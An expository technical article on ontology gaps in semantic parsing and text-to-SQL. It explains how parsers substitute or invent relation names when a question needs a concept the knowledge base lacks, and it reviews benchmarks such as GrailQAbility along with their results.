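# Ontology gaps in question answering: what models do when the concept they need has no symbol

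## How a question is turned into a query over a fixed set of symbols

Knowledge base question answering means answering ordinary-language questions from a store of structured facts. The store, or knowledge base, might be Wikidata, the collaborative database behind Wikipedia, or a company's own records. Many systems use two programs. The first translates the question into a formal query, called a logical form, and the second runs the query and returns the result. Researchers call the translation step semantic parsing.

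*Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) traces the idea to the 1960s and to early systems such as LUNAR, which answered questions about moon rocks from a database. Programmers wrote the translation rules for those systems by hand, and the rules did not work far beyond their narrow subjects. Later parsers learned from examples, and the current kind is usually a neural language model trained on questions paired with their logical forms. As in LUNAR's day, a logical form can still use only names that the store accepts, and somebody fixed that set before the question came in.

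### From the question to Paris

Take the question "What is the capital of France?" A knowledge base of the usual design stores each fact as a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. State Library Victoria's *How to query Wikidata* (2025), a beginner's guide, has the example "Paris", "is capital of", "France". The things at either end of such a triple are entities. In Wikidata every entity has a code that starts with Q and every relation a code that starts with P, so France is Q142 and the relation "capital" is P36. The guide gives the whole query in SPARQL, the language for querying stores of this kind:

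```
SELECT ?capital WHERE { wd:Q142 wdt:P36 ?capital . }
```

The word with the question mark is a variable, a blank for the query engine to fill. The engine looks for triples that start with Q142 and P36 and returns the third item in each. Here that is Q90, and looking up its English label gives "Paris".

The parser does a fairly small part of this. It has to link the word "France" to Q142, pick P36 for "the capital of", and put the blank in the right place. It doesn't need to know that the answer is Paris. Liang treats this division of labour as inherited from formal logic, where the symbols in an expression are only marks until someone evaluates them against a particular body of facts. Similarly, a person can understand "What is the largest prime less than 10?" without working out that the answer is 7.

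Other languages for logical forms spell out the steps. *KQA Pro* (Cao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced one called KoPL, which has 27 basic functions, together with 117,970 questions over a part of Wikidata. In KoPL, the France question would roughly be "find France, follow the relation 'capital' forward, give the name of what is there". The relation appears as a plain English word rather than a code.

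*Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (Patidar, Faldu and colleagues, 2022) divides a knowledge base into two layers. The ontology, or schema, lists the types of thing there can be (city, country, person) and the relations that can hold between them. The second layer holds the entities and the facts. If E is the set of entities and R the set of relations, the facts are a subset of E × R × E, so every fact takes its middle term from R. A query that uses a relation outside R matches no facts. For a parser, then, the ontology is the symbol inventory, the complete set of names that the target system accepts.

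These inventories vary widely in size. The knowledge base behind KQA Pro has 363 relations, 794 types and 846 attributes. An attribute links an entity to a plain value, such as a height in centimetres. Wikidata as a whole has more than 10,000 properties, its term for relations and attributes together, according to *Handling Ontology Gaps in Semantic Parsing* (Bacciu, Damonte and colleagues, 2024).

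Different ontologies have different symbols, so the same question can need quite different logical forms. *Sentence Rewriting for Semantic Parsing* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the population of Berlin. If an ontology has a relation "population", the query looks up its value for Berlin. If it has only "person" and "live", the query counts every x such that x is a person and x lives in Berlin. An ontology can also express a concept it has no symbol for by combining other symbols, such as "child" and "female" for "daughter".

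Other systems also turn requests into queries or commands over a fixed set of symbols. In an SQL database, a table of countries might have a column named "capital", and the query would select that column from the row for France. The column plays the same role as P36 in Wikidata. Liang sets a database question beside the request "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow", whose logical form is a call to a calendar program that accepts a fixed list of calls. *Practical Semantic Parsing for Spoken Language Understanding* (Damonte, Chung and Goel, 2019) applied a single parsing framework to both question answering and commands for a commercial voice assistant. When a present-day assistant picks a tool by name, the list of tools is its symbol inventory.

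### Word pieces and relation names

How a parser produces the names makes a large difference to the mistakes open to it. Suppose first that it chooses from a closed list. The parsers in Liang's survey are of this sort. A grammar pairs words with logical symbols and generates a set of candidates, and the model gives each candidate d a score, which it turns into a probability:

p(d) = exp(score(d)) / Σ exp(score(d′)), where the sum runs over all the candidates d′.

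For the question about primes, Liang's small grammar yields two candidates. One takes the largest prime below 10, and the other, because of a bad rule, takes the smallest. The right candidate scores +1 and the wrong one −1, which gives them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Both consist entirely of symbols from the grammar, so a decoder (the part of the model that produces the output) that chooses from this list cannot produce a query containing any other symbol.

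The formula makes the candidates' probabilities add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". It also uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of −9 and −11 give 0.88 and 0.12, just as +1 and −1 do, although a score of −9 might mean that even the better candidate is a very poor fit. The system returns nothing only if the grammar generates no candidates. Otherwise it returns one of the candidates, even if they all fit poorly.

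Modern language models write text in word pieces rather than choosing whole names from a list. A piece may be a short word, part of a longer one or a single character. The set of pieces is the token vocabulary, and the model can emit any of its tens of thousands of pieces at each step (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021, *PICARD*). The token vocabulary is easy to confuse with the symbol inventory because both are fixed, but it contains word pieces rather than whole names.

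A model that writes relation names piece by piece can produce a name that is not in the inventory, even when every piece is valid. For example, suppose the inventory contains two relations, "military rank" and "academic degree", and the token vocabulary contains the four pieces "military", "academic", "rank" and "degree". The model needs all four pieces to write the two real names, but it can also combine them into "academic rank", which is not in the inventory. That name looks like a relation the ontology would include, and it seems to fit a question about whether someone is a full professor.

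A realistic vocabulary of 30,000 pieces allows 30,000³, or 27 trillion, strings of three pieces, whereas KQA Pro has 363 relations. Training pushes a model strongly towards the strings it has seen, but the way it generates text does not rule out the others.

Scholak and colleagues give a real example from Spider, a standard collection of questions over SQL databases. The question asks for the email, cell phone and home phone of each professional in a database about dog kennels. Their model, a version of Google's T5 fine-tuned for this task, wrote a query that selected the columns email_address, cell_phone and home_phone. The first and third exist, but there is no cell_phone column because the cell phone numbers are in cell_number. The mistake probably came from the words "cell phone" in the question and the home_phone column in the same table. Of the queries that their largest model wrote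 for the Spider development questions, 12% failed with an error when run. Some of these failures may have had other causes, such as malformed queries or columns taken from the wrong table, so at most 12% of the queries failed because they used a name that doesn't exist in the database.

Earlier systems prevented invalid queries by giving the model a special vocabulary or architecture that could not produce them. Scholak and colleagues explain that these designs did not fit general-purpose language models, which come with a predefined vocabulary. Another remedy, constrained decoding, keeps the model's vocabulary and, as the model generates a query, blocks tokens that would make it invalid.

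Using codes instead of names does not remove the difficulty. The digits used to write P36 can also form other codes, many of which belong to real relations. In Wikidata, P569 is the date of birth and P570 is the date of death, so a model that is off by one writes a query that runs without an error but returns the wrong date.

### What a missing entry means

A correct query can also return no results. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) discusses what to conclude when this happens, using the example of an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If a search finds no entry in which Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the sensible conclusion is that the flight does not serve that route. The airline does not need to record this explicitly, because its list of flights is complete. Reiter's term for this, still in use, is the closed-world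 assumption: a statement is false if it does not follow from what the database records.

Under the open-world assumption, by contrast, a missing entry does not show that a fact is false. Only what follows from the recorded facts counts as an answer, and everything else remains unknown. Reiter illustrates the difference with a school of four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that a teaches A and B, that b teaches B, and that c teaches C. If asked who does not teach B, a person reading the list would probably answer c and d. The open-world answer is the empty set, because nothing in the database implies that c or d does not teach B. To get c and d, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts as well as the four positive ones, and in a large database the negative facts far outnumber the positive.

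Reiter made clear that the shortcut presumes total knowledge of the subject. If the school were unsure whether a teaches C, it could not leave that entry blank and still read blanks as "no". He thought the presumption justified in most applications, and it surely is for an airline's timetable. It looks much less justified for a store like Wikidata, where a person with no recorded spouse may be unmarried or may have a spouse whom no volunteer has added.

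Reiter's formal definition of the closed-world assumption denies only statements that the database's existing predicates (the logician's word for relations) can express. For every predicate P in the database and every combination t of constants, it adds "not P(t)" wherever P(t) does not follow from the records. Suppose a passenger wants to know whether flight 103 allows dogs in the cabin, and the database has no relation that concerns animals. The closed-world assumption then gives neither yes nor no, because the database's language cannot express the statement that the flight allows dogs.

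### The assumption in the training data

A parser that has only learned to produce queries will turn the question about dogs into a query anyway, because every question in its training data came with one. KQA Pro is a good example, since Cao and colleagues describe in detail how they built it. A program sampled entities, relations and values from the knowledge base and put them into templates to produce a stilted English question together with a KoPL program and a SPARQL query. The program kept only questions with a unique answer. Crowd workers then rewrote the stilted questions in natural English, and the researchers removed any that workers marked as confusing. Because each question and its logical form were generated from the same sample, the dataset could not include a question without a logical form.

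Learning from answers instead of logical forms also assumes that the available symbols can express the question. In the version Liang describes, training raises the combined probability of all the candidate logical forms that produce the correct answer when run. If no candidate expresses the question, training either has nothing to raise or, worse, raises the probability of a candidate that reaches the right answer by luck.

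Patidar and colleagues count a question as answerable if it has a logical form that runs without error and returns a non-empty answer. They describe the standard task as answering a question on the assumption that it is answerable, and the benchmarks they cite, including KQA Pro, contained only answerable questions. Bacciu and colleagues write that existing tasks assume every input has a valid logical form, so a parser must always produce one and has no way to indicate that it cannot.

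Bacciu and colleagues call this a closed-world assumption too, so the term covers two different ideas. Reiter's assumption is about facts. It determines how a system interprets an empty result, and the owner of a database can check whether the records are complete enough to justify it. The parser's assumption is about symbols, and it takes effect before any query runs. An airline's flight records can be complete, which satisfies Reiter's assumption, and passengers may still ask about dogs, for which the parser has no symbol. An ontology gap is a question of this kind, one that belongs to the system's task but needs a concept the inventory cannot express. The usual training data contain no examples of one.

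Reading comprehension researchers once made a similar assumption. The first version of SQuAD (2016), a collection of questions about short paragraphs, included only questions assumed to be answerable from their paragraphs. The second version (2018) added questions that the paragraphs do not answer.

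## What an ontology gap is and what it is not

A question has an ontology gap when it belongs to the system's task but every logical form that would express it needs at least one symbol outside the inventory. The question about dogs on flight 103 has such a gap because no combination of symbols for flights and cities can express a query about animals.

The word "every" matters because a question often has more than one correct logical form, and there is no gap if any one of them stays within the inventory. "Express" also needs a standard, and research on text-to-SQL, the translation of questions into SQL queries, has a usable one. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) treats two queries as different if some state of the database would make their results differ. By the same reasoning, a query expresses a question if it would return the right answer whatever the facts were, not just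 for today's facts.

### Four classes of error

Bacciu and colleagues sort a parser's errors into four classes. Suppose the task is to answer factual questions, and the ontology has symbols for France and for "capital of". If the parser turns "What is the capital of France?" into a query about the weather in France, it has made an in-ontology error, because the ontology has the right symbol. "What is the crime rate of France?" is out-of-ontology if the ontology has no symbol for crime rate. The parser cannot write a correct query for this question, and it might write one for the population of France instead. "Switch on the lights!" is out-of-domain because it isn't a factual question, and the correct output is an empty query. The last class, non-executable output, covers any query that the engine cannot run.

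These classes overlap because non-executable output is a property of the query, while the other three depend on how the question relates to the task and the ontology. Bacciu and colleagues tested their parser on questions whose symbols they had kept out of its training. More than half of its queries failed to run, so those cases belonged to two classes.

Such failures do little harm, since the user gets no answer, but they also give little information. The cell_phone query in the dog-kennel database failed because of misnaming, in which the concept is in the inventory but the model gets its name wrong. An engineer who saw only the error message might conclude that the database had no cell phone numbers.

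Queries that run are even harder to classify. The weather query and the population query both return a value for France, but neither shows whether the parser overlooked the right symbol or the inventory didn't contain one. Finding out requires comparing the question with the full inventory.

### Domain-adjacent questions

Ferguson, Christensen and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Domain Adjacent Instances for Semantic Parsers*, described nearly the same problem as ontology gaps six years before Bacciu and colleagues presented their work as the first to address such gaps in this kind of parsing. Their example is an air travel booking system with symbols for buying a ticket, checking a flight's status, switching flights and cancelling them. "Transfer $200 to checking" is plainly outside its domain. "Change my seat to 23A" is about air travel, but the system has no symbol for seats. Ferguson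 and colleagues call requests like this domain-adjacent. The parser might parse the seat request as a request to change flights, and because other software acts on the output, the passenger could be moved to a different flight.

Their formal definition assumes an ideal parser. Let Φ be the set of sentences whose meaning some logical form in the schema can represent. A domain-adjacent sentence lies outside Φ but shares its topic with the sentences inside. Users know roughly what a system is for but seldom know exactly what it can do, so most of the unparseable sentences it receives will be domain-adjacent. These sentences also sound like parseable ones. For example, a passenger asking for a San Francisco flight's arrival gate uses much the same words as one asking for the flight's status, but the schema has a symbol only for the status.

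Domain-adjacency depends on a shared topic, while an ontology gap depends on a shared task. The two nearly coincide in practice, and neither has a sharp boundary. "Switch on the lights!" is out-of-domain for a factual question-answering system, but it would be an ontology gap for a home assistant that controls the heating and the door locks but not the lights. Ferguson and colleagues list a search for Thai restaurants in San Francisco as out-of-domain, though it could be relevant to someone travelling there. The boundary depends on how broadly the system's owner describes its task.

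Some on-topic requests fail because the query language lacks an operation, even though the ontology may be complete. *SQUAB* (Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti, 2025) gives the example of asking a basketball database for the final score of the Chicago Bulls' next game. Adding columns would not help, because standard SQL cannot forecast. A request for a bar chart of word counts fails in the same way, even if the counts are in the table.

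### Missing symbols and missing facts

A question can also go unanswered because the knowledge base has the right relation but lacks the fact. Patidar and colleagues require a system to distinguish the two cases. If a relation or type is missing, no valid query exists, and the system should label the query NK, for "no knowledge". If only a fact is missing, the system should still produce the correct query and label the answer NA, for "no answer".

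Sawhney, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability*, put one question to three small knowledge bases: "Which book was illustrated by Quentin Blake?" The first has an "illustrator" relation and a fact linking Blake to *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, so the query returns that book. The second has the relation but no such fact for Blake, so the same query is correct but returns nothing. The third has relations for writers, designers and people who wrote forewords, but none for illustrators. No correct query exists there, although a query using any of those three relations runs and returns a book.

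The difference matters when a system treats an empty result as a mistake. The earlier system that Sawhney and colleagues adapted kept revising its query until it got a non-empty answer. This approach discards a correct query when the illustrator fact is missing, and it favours the wrong designer query when the relation is missing, because that query returns something.

Whether a fact or a relation is missing, the system should give the user no answer, so it can correctly give no answer for the wrong reason. Patidar and colleagues found that some systems did this. Someone can add a missing fact without changing the parser, but fixing a missing relation requires adding a symbol to the ontology and getting the parser to use it. *User First Intelligence* (2026), a framework for analysing search queries, therefore reports both the share of questions its ontology can express and the share of those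 that get an answer.

Under the open-world assumption, a system that gets an empty result from a correct query should report that it found no entry, not that Blake illustrated no books. *OA-RAG* (2026), a system in which a language model queries an ontology, applies the same rule to its own checks.

Missing entities don't fit clearly into either of the two cases, and researchers classify them differently. Patidar and colleagues delete a researcher, R. Socher, from a knowledge base and label a question that mentions him NK, because no valid query can refer to him. Sawhney and colleagues group missing entities with missing facts. Bacciu and colleagues count the symbol for France as part of the ontology, which would make a missing country an ontology gap, although their experiments withheld only symbols for relations and attributes.

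Part of the disagreement comes from the query language. *PRACTIQ* (Dong, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking for the home ground of the New York Yankees in a table of teams from a Cornish league. SQL accepts any text as a search value, so a query for the Yankees is valid and returns no rows. A Wikidata query needs a Q code, so a team without one cannot appear in it. Since an ontology is a list of types and relations, it seems cleaner to treat a missing entity as missing data rather than an ontology gap, even when it prevents a query. Programs that link names to entities can often return a "nil" entity when they find no match. The usual parser has no such option for relations.

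### False premises and ambiguous wording

Patidar and colleagues mention that a query can also return nothing because the question assumes something false. In their example knowledge base, C. Manning works at Stanford, and someone asks at which European university he works. The knowledge base could contain every symbol the question needs, and the query would run but return nothing, just as it would if a fact were missing. To recognise the false assumption, the system needs grounds for thinking that the records of Manning's employers are complete, or other evidence that he has no European post.

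The right response is to correct the premise. *CREPE* (2022) notes that earlier work classified questions with false presuppositions as unanswerable, and argues that a correction is an answer. In a user study in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021), pointing out the doubtful presupposition was the more effective reply to many supposedly unanswerable questions. False presuppositions are fairly common. *CREPE* found them in 25% of questions from online forums. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations by hand and found them in about 13%.

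The premise of the crime-rate question is true, since France does have a crime rate. The only false assumption is that the knowledge base covers it. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless classifies missing columns and relations as "flawed premises", and an ontology gap could fall under any of three subcategories in its scheme. The label is defensible if the premise is about the database, but it can lead to the wrong reply. A system that handled the crime-rate question as it handles the Manning question would tell the user that France has no crime rate.

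Ambiguity is easier to separate from a gap, at least in principle. Sullutrone and colleagues define it by counting the non-equivalent queries that correctly answer a question. A question with two or more is ambiguous, and one with none is unanswerable. In an example from Dong and colleagues, "What is the maximum capacity of all stadiums?" is ambiguous because the table has separate columns for standing and seating capacity. The system can ask which capacity the user means, or return both. A count of zero does not prove an ontology gap, because questions outside the domain and questions that depend on a definition nobody has supplied also have no correct query.

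The best figures on how often these problems arise in use come from *Know What I don't Know* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which examined about 3,000 questions on which a commercial text-to-SQL product had failed. Nearly 20% of the questions were problematic. Of these, 55% were ambiguous and 30% mentioned a concept that had no column in the table, so missing columns account for about 6% of the failures. In one such case, a user asked for model names sorted by sales from a table with only brands, sales and years, and the product returned the brands. This is substitution, using a valid symbol with a different meaning in place of the missing one.

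### A missing name or a missing concept

An ontology can lack a symbol for a concept and still express it by combining other symbols, just as "child" and "female" together can express "daughter". Bacciu and colleagues' example treats the crime-rate question as out-of-ontology because the ontology has no symbol for "crime rate of", but that reason is not sufficient. If the ontology has the number of recorded crimes and the population, and the query language can divide, then crimes divided by population is a correct logical form. Their general definition allows for this, since it depends only on whether the ontology contains the symbols that a correct query requires. The quantities must still match the concept. Counts of murders alone would give the murder rate, and dividing one year's crimes by another year's population would not give the crime rate for either year.

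Wang, Gao and colleagues report a similar case as unanswerable. A user asks for China's balance of trade, and the table has imports and exports. Their product failed because it lacked the formula, exports minus imports. The table could already express the question, so the gap was in the model's knowledge. A current language model can supply the formula and answer the question from the same table.

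Benchmarks contain many such concepts. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023) introduced *BIRD*, a text-to-SQL collection in which 24.5% of questions involve numeric computing and 7.2% involve synonyms. *VCoT-SQL* (2026) works through a *BIRD* question about the "eligible free rate" of schools. The question comes with a formula for the rate, which divides the number of pupils who get free meals by enrolment. The same table also has a column called "Percent (%) Eligible Free (K-12)", according to the column list in *PTD-SQL* (2024). The database can therefore express the concept in two ways, but a search for a column called "eligible free rate" would find neither.

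A formula helps only if someone has specified it. Papicchio and colleagues include a request for LeBron James's "efficiency score" from a table with his team and two shooting percentages. They say SQL could calculate the score if the database defined it. The request is an ontology gap under the usual basketball formula, which also needs figures the table lacks, such as rebounds and assists, but it would not be one under a simpler formula based on shooting percentages.

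### Relations that are close but not the same

Often the inventory has a relation that nearly fits. Patidar and colleagues removed the relation that groups football leagues into league systems, and a model returned 152 leagues that play the same sport when the correct list had seven. "Same sport" is far broader than "same system". A near match can also be too narrow, as "murders" is for "crimes", or only overlap with the needed concept, as "designer" does with "illustrator". All of these are gaps if the test is whether the query would give the right answer however the facts had turned out.

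Applied strictly, however, the same standard would find gaps nearly everywhere, since few stored relations match an ordinary word exactly. Sawhney and colleagues mention a question about a person "from" a country when the knowledge base has only "born in" and "works in". Many speakers would accept "born in" as one meaning of "from", fewer would accept "works in", and somebody who means citizenship would accept neither. If a relation is a plausible reading of the question, the question is ambiguous and the system should ask what the user meant. The system has an ontology gap if the relation is only close to what the user meant, and it can then at most offer that relation, clearly labelled. Telling these cases apart takes judgement about language, and two careful annotators could disagree.

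### Symbols the model has never seen

A symbol may also exist in the knowledge base but be absent from the model's training. Bacciu and colleagues created their test cases this way. Their source data contain a "cause of death" relation, but they left the questions that use it out of the parser's training set. They then counted rejection as the correct response to any question that needed the relation.

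Strictly, these questions have no ontology gap, because a valid query exists and a parser that wrote "cause of death" would be right. Patidar and colleagues call an answerable question "zero-shot" if it needs a symbol unseen in training, and they expect the system to answer it. They create ontology gaps by deleting relations from the knowledge base itself. They therefore reward a query where the other researchers reward a refusal. Ferguson and colleagues also use the stricter definition, because they define domain-adjacency by the output schema and not by the training data.

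If a parser can use only what it learned in training, the user gets a wrong answer whether the needed symbol is unfamiliar to the parser or missing from the ontology. The two problems need different remedies, however. Giving the parser the names of the available relations along with the question may help it use an unfamiliar symbol, but will not help when the symbol does not exist.

### Inexpressible is not the same as unanswerable

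Bacciu and colleagues asked the parser that had never seen "cause of death" the question "Did Christopher Columbus die from Covid before 2020?" It used "date of death" instead, and the query ran but gave a wrong answer. Columbus died before 2020, so a query that checks only the date would return "yes".

Suppose an ontology really has no relation for causes of death. The question of whether Columbus died of Covid then has a gap, because no query over that ontology can return a cause of death. The question is still easy to answer by comparing the date of death, which misled the parser, with the right date. Columbus died in 1506 and Covid appeared at the end of 2019, so the answer is no.

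That comparison still does not express the question. For somebody who died in 2021, it would show only that Covid was a possible cause of death. Dates can rule out a cause but cannot establish one, and ruling out Covid is enough to answer the question about Columbus. That question also has no false premise, since asking whether he died of Covid doesn't assume that he did.

So a question can be inexpressible and still have an answer that follows from the stored facts and some general knowledge. The Quentin Blake question is expressible but has no answer when the illustrator fact is missing. Patidar and colleagues allow for inference in one of their scoring schemes, which credits both "no answer" and the answer that the complete knowledge base would have returned. A system that infers an answer should give its reasoning, because the query alone does not support the conclusion.

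### What the system should reply

A refusal without a reason leaves the user unable to make most of these distinctions. Dong and colleagues criticise replies in an earlier dataset such as "Sorry, I can't answer this question using SQL", which give no reason and may discourage users from trying again. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that users could correct 90% of the problematic questions once they saw an explanation of what was wrong. The other 10% needed knowledge that the model lacked.

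| Notion | Example | Can the inventory express the question? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-ontology error, including misnaming | Capital of France, parsed as its weather | Yes | Correct the query |
| Ontology gap, or domain-adjacent request | Crime rate of France, with no crime data; a seat change in a system with no symbol for seats | No | Name the missing concept; offer a near match only under its own name |
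| Computable concept | Crime rate, with crime counts and population | Yes, by combining symbols | Compute it and state the formula |
| Symbol unseen in training | "Cause of death" is in the knowledge base but not in the training data | Yes | Use the symbol; decline if the model cannot |
| Missing fact | Blake's illustrations, with the relation but no entry | Yes, and the query returns nothing | Report that no entry was found |
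| Missing entity | The Yankees in a table of Cornish teams | In SQL yes; in Wikidata not without a code | Report that the name has no match |
| Missing operation | Final score of a future game | No, whatever the columns | Explain which operation the system lacks |
| Out-of-domain request | "Switch on the lights!" to a factual question-answering system | No | Explain what the system is for |
| False premise | Manning's European university | Usually yes | Correct the premise |
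| Ambiguity | Maximum stadium capacity, with two capacity columns | Yes, in two or more ways | Ask, or give each answer with its meaning |
| Inexpressible but answerable | Columbus and Covid, with no cause-of-death relation | No | Answer by inference and give the reasoning, or decline |
| Non-executable output | Any query that fails to run | Unknown from the failure alone | Give no answer until the cause is clear |

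## Substituting a known symbol and inventing a new one

When a query uses the wrong name for the concept a question asks about, the kind of mistake depends on whether the inventory can express that concept and whether the name exists.

| | The name is in the inventory | The name is not in the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory can express the concept | Ordinary in-ontology error: order ID used for order amount | Misnaming: "Date" for a column called "CreationDate" |
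| The inventory cannot express the concept | Substitution: rated voltage used for a missing frequency relation | Invention: a made-up "championship" relation for a missing "tournament" relation |

The order-ID mistake comes from *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), a study of language models working through database tasks on their own. One task was to count the orders above a certain figure, meaning the order amount. IBM's Granite 4 Small had been given the schema but still compared the figure with ORD_ID instead of ORD_AMT. The misnaming comes from *SERL-SQL* (2026), in which a model wrote "Date" for the "CreationDate" column of a table of post histories and got the error "no such column".

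Looking up the schema can correct misnaming. Granite 4 Small guessed table names at the start of its runs, and in the successful runs it then found the real names. If a model invents a symbol for a concept the schema lacks, the lookup can show only that the symbol doesn't exist, and the model then has to handle the question another way.

*Before Blaming the LLM, Diagnose the Workflow* (2026) traces these failures to different parts of a system. It attributes choosing the wrong symbol to the component that generates the query, and ontology coverage gaps and "awkward near-matches" to the language that component has to write in. A better generator would remove the order-ID mistake, but it still couldn't write a frequency query in a language with no symbol for frequency.

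A program can check whether a name exists, but it gives the same error message whether the model misnamed an existing symbol or invented one for a concept that has none. Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026), in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, tested five older models, from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 500 *BIRD* questions and on simpler questions leading up to them. Conflicts with the database schema were one of the two most common kinds of error. Each question had a working reference query, so these conflicts did not indicate an ontology gap.

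### If the parser cannot decline

Where the inventory can express the concept, a valid name may also be the right one. Where it cannot, neither column of the table has room for a correct query. A parser that must write a query for every question will therefore get every ontology gap wrong. The argument has three premises:

1. No logical form made up of the inventory's symbols expresses the question.
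2. The parser outputs a logical form for every question.
3. A logical form either uses only symbols from the inventory or uses at least one from outside it.

If the output uses only symbols from the inventory, the parser has substituted a different question. It may have done this by leaving out the condition it has no symbol for, which makes the question broader. If the output uses a symbol from outside the inventory, the parser has invented it, and the query engine has nothing to look up. Premise 3 is a matter of logic, but premises 1 and 2 are open to doubt.

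A capable parser would combine the symbols it has, as with "child" and "female" for "daughter". This doesn't contradict premise 1, because a question that some combination can express has no ontology gap by definition. Such combinations matter more for benchmarks, whose builders have to decide which questions have gaps. Sawhney and colleagues found questions that had two valid logical forms over the complete knowledge base, only one of which was recognised in the benchmark. When a deletion broke the recognised form, the question was labelled inexpressible, and their parser lost marks for writing the other form. Sullutrone and colleagues had a panel of language models try to write a query for each supposedly unanswerable question, and discarded any question for which the panel succeeded. They describe the remaining questions as unsolved, not as proven to have no query. A stronger panel might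 find combinations that theirs missed.

Premise 2 looks easier to get around. A parser with no formal way to decline could write a query that returns nothing, for instance by adding a condition that no entry can meet. The user would get no answer, much as with a refusal, but the empty result would imply that the system had searched for the right thing and found no entry. The method also fails for some questions. When nothing matches, a query that counts the flights allowing dogs returns 0 and a yes-or-no query returns "no", both of which look like ordinary answers.

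The surrounding software may not accept an empty result. *MaskSQL* (2025), a text-to-SQL system designed to protect private data, has a correction prompt that lists an empty result as one possible sign that the previous query was wrong. If the result was empty because of an ontology gap, the model then has to replace it with a wrong one.

A query that fails to run can also serve as a refusal if the system stops there, but many systems continue. *Beyond Seen Data* (2025) describes a parser based on Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B that generates several logical forms and outputs the highest-scoring one that runs. If none runs, the parser turns paths retrieved from the knowledge base into further candidates and ranks those. *Post-SQLFix* (2026) repairs failed SQL by prompting the model to replace an unknown column with one from a list of admissible columns, and not to invent any others. That is the right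 repair for "Date" and "CreationDate", but the list may also include columns that don't match the concept in the question. If the model picks one of those, the repair turns an invention, which the user would have noticed as an error, into a substitution that runs.

So the argument holds for the query itself, though a user may avoid a wrong answer by luck. That depends on how the rest of the system handles empty results and failed queries.

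Some early work avoided the problem by allowing symbols from outside the ontology and marking them as such. *Joint learning of ontology and semantic parser from text* (2016) mentions a parser whose logical forms mixed the vocabulary of Freebase, a large public knowledge base, with "underspecified predicates" for other words. A query engine cannot look up such a predicate. *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Parsing with both Distributional Statistics and Formal Knowledge* (2016) therefore combined Freebase with word statistics from a large set of web pages, and ranked the entities that might fill the blank in a question. Its evaluation could not use WebQuestions, the standard test set of the time, because the makers of that set had kept only questions that Freebase queries could express, so it did not test for ontology gaps.

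### Deleting symbols from Freebase

Patidar and colleagues built GrailQAbility to measure what parsers do when the knowledge base has a gap. They started from GrailQA, a large set of answerable questions over Freebase with a reference logical form for each, and deleted parts of the knowledge base. GrailQAbility has 50,507 questions, about a third of which the reduced knowledge base can no longer answer. Missing types, relations, entities and facts each account for roughly a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

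The parts of a knowledge base depend on each other, so the order of deletion matters. Removing a type also removes the relations attached to it and any entity that belongs to no other type. Removing a relation removes every fact that uses it. Patidar and colleagues therefore deleted types first, then relations, entities and facts. After each deletion they relabelled the affected questions. A question with several answers stayed answerable until the deletions had made all of them unreachable. They were more likely to delete rarely used types and relations, reasoning that a real knowledge base is less likely to lack its best-known parts.

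Because the researchers removed the concepts themselves, they know exactly what is missing. But every missing concept is one that Freebase's designers had once thought of. The method therefore doesn't cover questions that no version of Freebase could express, like those excluded from WebQuestions.

Patidar and colleagues tested three parsers that had led the published results on GrailQA. All three retrieve material from the knowledge base and then write a logical form:

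- RnG-KBQA searches the knowledge base for candidate logical forms, ranks them, and gives the best to Google's T5, which writes the final one freely.
- ReTraCk retrieves relations and types instead, and builds the logical form under a grammar that admits only valid symbols.
- TIARA retrieves both candidate forms and schema elements, and uses T5 with constrained decoding.

The researchers first trained each parser only on answerable questions, as its designers had. They then tried two adaptations. One added the unanswerable questions to the training data, with "no logical form" as the output wherever a symbol was missing. The other made a parser decline when its score for the entities or for the logical form fell below a threshold tuned on separate questions.

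The main measure is exact match, which requires the parser to produce the reference logical form, or to decline if a symbol is missing. If a fact is missing, the parser must still produce the correct query. The figures are percentages, and the last two columns cover subsets of the unanswerable questions.

| Parser | Training questions | Threshold | Answerable | Unanswerable | Missing relation | Missing fact |
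|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RnG-KBQA | Answerable only | No | 74.2 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| RnG-KBQA | Answerable only | Yes | 68.5 | 33.6 | 46.6 | 13.9 |
| RnG-KBQA | Both kinds | No | 72.6 | 59.4 | 66.6 | 39.1 |
| RnG-KBQA | Both kinds | Yes | 68.1 | 67.2 | 85.5 | 32.5 |
| ReTraCk | Answerable only | No | 62.4 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 11.9 |
| ReTraCk | Answerable only | Yes | 61.2 | 33.4 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
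| ReTraCk | Both kinds | No | 57.3 | 54.7 | 74.4 | 10.8 |
| ReTraCk | Both kinds | Yes | 57.1 | 55.5 | 76.0 | 10.8 |
| TIARA | Answerable only | No | 79.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 26.3 |
| TIARA | Answerable only | Yes | 74.1 | 41.8 | 48.7 | 20.9 |
| TIARA | Both kinds | No | 78.3 | 52.3 | 40.5 | 63.7 |
| TIARA | Both kinds | Yes | 74.0 | 69.8 | 77.1 | 53.4 |

TIARA scored 79.2% on answerable questions but only 9.0% on unanswerable ones, and even the 9.0% overstates how well it handles missing symbols. All of that credit came from questions with missing data, for which the right output is an ordinary query. On missing relations and missing types, TIARA and RnG-KBQA both scored 0.0%, as expected for parsers that cannot decline to answer.

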